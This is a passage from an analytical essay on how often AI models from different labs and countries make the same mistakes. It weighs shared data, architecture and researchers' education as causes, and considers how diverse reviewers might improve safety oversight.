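No comparable experiment exists for the safety staff of AI labs. Researchers have instead measured how often different labs' models make the same mistakes. This evidence is indirect, because a model can give a wrong answer even if nobody at the lab made an error of judgement. But if differences between labs' staff lead to different models, the models should make different mistakes.

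In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the missile experiment with AI models instead of students. They used three programming languages and 23 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 trial cases. In the million tests that followed, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected. The most common mistake was to draw the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. Majority votes among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that produced more than half of all the failures.

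Results from multiple-choice tests are similar. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two of 71 models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. After adjusting for accuracy, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about two percentage points more often than other pairs. In a second set of 349 models, the difference was about seven points. Among fifteen models that took an exam on Colombian law, those that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026).

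Better models do not seem to make more varied mistakes. To measure this fairly, an analyst has to remove the agreement that comes from both models usually being right:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If this happens on 91% of questions, halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used a refined version of this measure that also accounts for which wrong answer each model prefers and how strongly. They found that models' mistakes become more alike as they become more capable.

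In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had newer models judge which of two answers was better. Labs use such judgements to train and evaluate other models. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. By the standard formula, n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ), three judges with that correlation provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

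Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared 67 models from 21 developers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). Chen also proved that one cannot determine how often a whole group fails at once from the average correlation between pairs of models, so a regulator worried that every lab will miss the same flaw would have to measure that rate directly.

Three of these studies allow a comparison between models from the same developer and models from different ones:

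| Measure | Same developer | Different developers |
|---|---|---|
| Failing programs that fail on exactly the same tests (Ron and colleagues) | 65% | 55% |
| Correlation of errors, leading judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Correlation of errors, mixed questions (Chen) | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Correlation of errors, harder questions (Chen) | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The first row compares coding systems, which mostly correspond to developers. In every row, models from different developers make mistakes nearly as similar as those of models from the same developer. Company-specific factors, including staff, therefore seem to explain only a small part of the similarity. Most of it must come from something the companies share. That could include the education of the field as a whole, but two particular labs having researchers who studied at the same places is unlikely to add much.

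Shared errors are not inevitable, however. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.12 between the error patterns of Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, compared with an average of 0.90 among eight other models.

### Do models from one country make the same mistakes?

Nearly all of DeepSeek's researchers studied or worked at Chinese institutions, which makes it a useful contrast. If researchers' education shapes models' errors, American models should share more errors with each other than with Chinese ones.

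The clearest sign of this comes from *CIBuzzBench* (2026), a test of Chinese internet slang. When models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google chose the wrong English equivalent, they usually chose a phrase with a similar use but a different meaning. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models more often chose literal translations. Two other studies found national differences with more obvious causes. In *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* (2026), American models did 13.6% better on American planning scenarios than on Chinese ones, while Chinese models did about equally well on both. The study attributes this to the American models' mostly English training documents. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) found that 18.7% of Chinese models' responses to Chinese-language prompts presented a topic in line with the Chinese state's position, compared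 with 6.4% for other models. Government rules on content are a likelier cause of this difference than the developers' academic training.

Other results do not divide by country. *Not a Monolith* (2026) studied how AI agents cooperate and found that Chinese and Western models both averaged 5% on its main measure. Chinese models ranged from 1% to 9% and Western ones from 2% to 14%. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) found no detectable difference between American and Chinese models in the overall direction of their social biases. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that American values persist in Chinese models.

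Most of these studies compare the averages of two groups, but two models can have the same average bias and still make mistakes on entirely different questions. Chen's 67 models include many from each country, so sorting the pairs of models by country would test for shared mistakes more directly. Even then, a gap between countries could reflect language, law or data as easily as education.

### Other explanations for similar models

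Models could make similar mistakes for several reasons unrelated to where researchers studied. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that buying from different vendors is weak evidence of independence, because vendors use overlapping public data, build on common models and evaluate against the same tests. Testing each explanation requires a separate comparison.

| Possible cause | Comparison that would isolate it |
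|---|---|
| Shared data | One team trains models on different data, and different teams train models on the same data |
| Similar architecture | Models with different designs learn from the same data |
| Shared benchmarks | Errors on well-known public tests, set against errors on new, unpublished ones |
| Training on another model's outputs | Agreement with the suspected source among models built before and after its release |
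| Researchers' shared training | Teams from the same and from different doctoral groups work with the same model, data and tools |

There is already evidence for some of these causes. In Kim and colleagues' larger set, sharing an architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by nearly eight percentage points. The study also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies had announced no connection between them. One model may have been trained on the other's outputs, or both may come from a common source. Their developers' education is very unlikely to explain such a close match.

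Other causes of shared mistakes look weaker. Hossain and colleagues trained three open models on preferences between answers, a common step in making chatbots, and the models' errors became slightly less alike. Adjusting for question difficulty barely changed the correlation between leading models, but the adjustment measured difficulty by how weaker models did, so it could miss questions that are hard only for the best ones. Mistakes in the answer key can also make models seem to err together. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) flagged 5.5% of its questions as possibly having a wrong answer, but removing them changed the shared error by only about 5%.

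Comparing actual labs would not settle whether researchers' training matters. Too few pairs of labs have leaders linked through an advisor for an analyst to separate the advisor's influence from differences in data, architecture and staff.

An experiment like Knight and Leveson's would be more informative. Researchers could plant 50 flaws in a model and ask several small teams from each of ten doctoral groups to find them, giving every team the same tools and time. The teams' members should never have worked for the same company. If two teams from one group miss the same flaws more often than two equally successful teams from different groups, the first pair's common background is the likely reason.

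This would not separate the training effect from the selection effect, but that distinction matters less to a lab deciding whom to hire than to a university that wants to fix the problem by changing how it teaches. If former students of one professor overlook the same flaws, hiring two of them to check each other's work is a poor idea whichever effect is responsible.

### When a common education helps

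Shared training can make teams better as well as making them fail together, because good methods also spread through teaching. The example has so far left out this improvement. Suppose a doctoral programme teaches a well-tested way of finding flaws, and its graduates fail on only 20% of the hard tenth and 1% of the rest. The next table compares two such teams with the earlier pairs.

| Two teams | Each team's failure rate | Both miss a flaw | At least one misses it |
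|---|---|---|---|
| Same training | 10% | 6.8% | 13.2% |
| Independent failures | 10% | 1.0% | 19.0% |
| Different training, different hard tenths | 10% | 0.4% | 19.6% |
| Same training, better method | 2.9% | 0.4% | 5.4% |

The two teams with the better method miss the same flaw about as rarely as the two teams with different training, although they do so about five times as often as they would if their errors were independent. A regulator who looked only at the correlation would prefer the teams with different training, even though each of them misses a flaw more than twice as often as each team with the better method.

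The last column is a problem for the usual argument for diversity. Joint failure is the right measure if one lab's discovery protects everyone, for example because the lab publishes a warning and its competitors act on it. But if each lab releases its own model and a single dangerous release is enough to cause a disaster, the right measure is the chance that at least one lab misses the flaw. With failure rates fixed at 10%, different training raises this chance from 13.2% to 19.6%, because the labs' mistakes are spread over more flaws. Diversity therefore does little good unless labs share what they find.

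A common education may also make it easier for labs to understand each other's warnings. Leike could show what was wrong with Legg's measure of intelligence partly because he had mastered the theory behind it. A critic from another field might have had the same doubt but not the mathematics to prove it. Aircraft makers have faced a similar choice between diversity and communication. Airbus used diverse software in the A320's flight controls, while Boeing decided against it for the 777. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing thought keeping the teams separate would restrict communication between software and system engineers, which helps to catch errors in the requirements.

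But people who share a framework may also fail to question it. Leike found the fault while working inside Hutter's theory, so his case does not show that students of one professor will notice when the whole approach is unsuitable. The argument for a common education is stronger for methods with a record of finding real flaws than for assumptions that nobody has tested.

### What hiring from other lineages would change

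A lab that recruits from other doctoral groups could gain reviewers who find different problems hard. They do not have to be as good as the existing staff to help. In the example, an outsider who is equally likely to miss any problem would have to miss more than 68% of them to add less protection than a second insider. That holds only if the outsider works separately and can raise an alarm alone. The calculation also ignores false alarms, which a weaker reviewer would probably raise more often.

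Giving outsiders one vote among many would waste much of this advantage. On the Colombian law exam, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5% and a majority vote on only 84.3%. A lone reviewer who spots a real flaw could be outvoted in the same way. The lab would do better to let any reviewer delay a release until someone has answered the objection.

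Recruiting from a different university is a poor way to get this variety, because the programs written at Virginia and Irvine shared many failures. Doctoral lineage is a better guide, since researchers who had the same advisor resemble each other in style more than those who only attended the same university, but nobody has shown that they also tend to overlook the same flaws. A lab could test candidates directly by giving them a model with known flaws and hiring those who find what the current staff missed.

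New recruits cannot correct a flaw in a task if the lab asks them only to carry it out. Ron and colleagues traced some failures to an ambiguous specification. Similarly, if every lab adopts a safety standard that omits some danger, reviewers of any background can apply the standard perfectly and still miss that danger. Littlewood and colleagues think it is justified to use people with varied expertise to review requirements. A lab could do the equivalent by having people from other fields help decide what to test for.

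Hiring would also do little to reduce the errors that models share because of their data, and these errors matter more as labs rely on models to check other models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. A lab that replaces human reviewers with AI judges could lose more variety than it gains by recruiting from new lineages. Using a different kind of model may help more. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. Adding the small models to a panel of six leading ones raised the accuracy of its majority vote from 90% to 91.5%, but GPT, Claude and Grok on their own still did better, with 93.3%.
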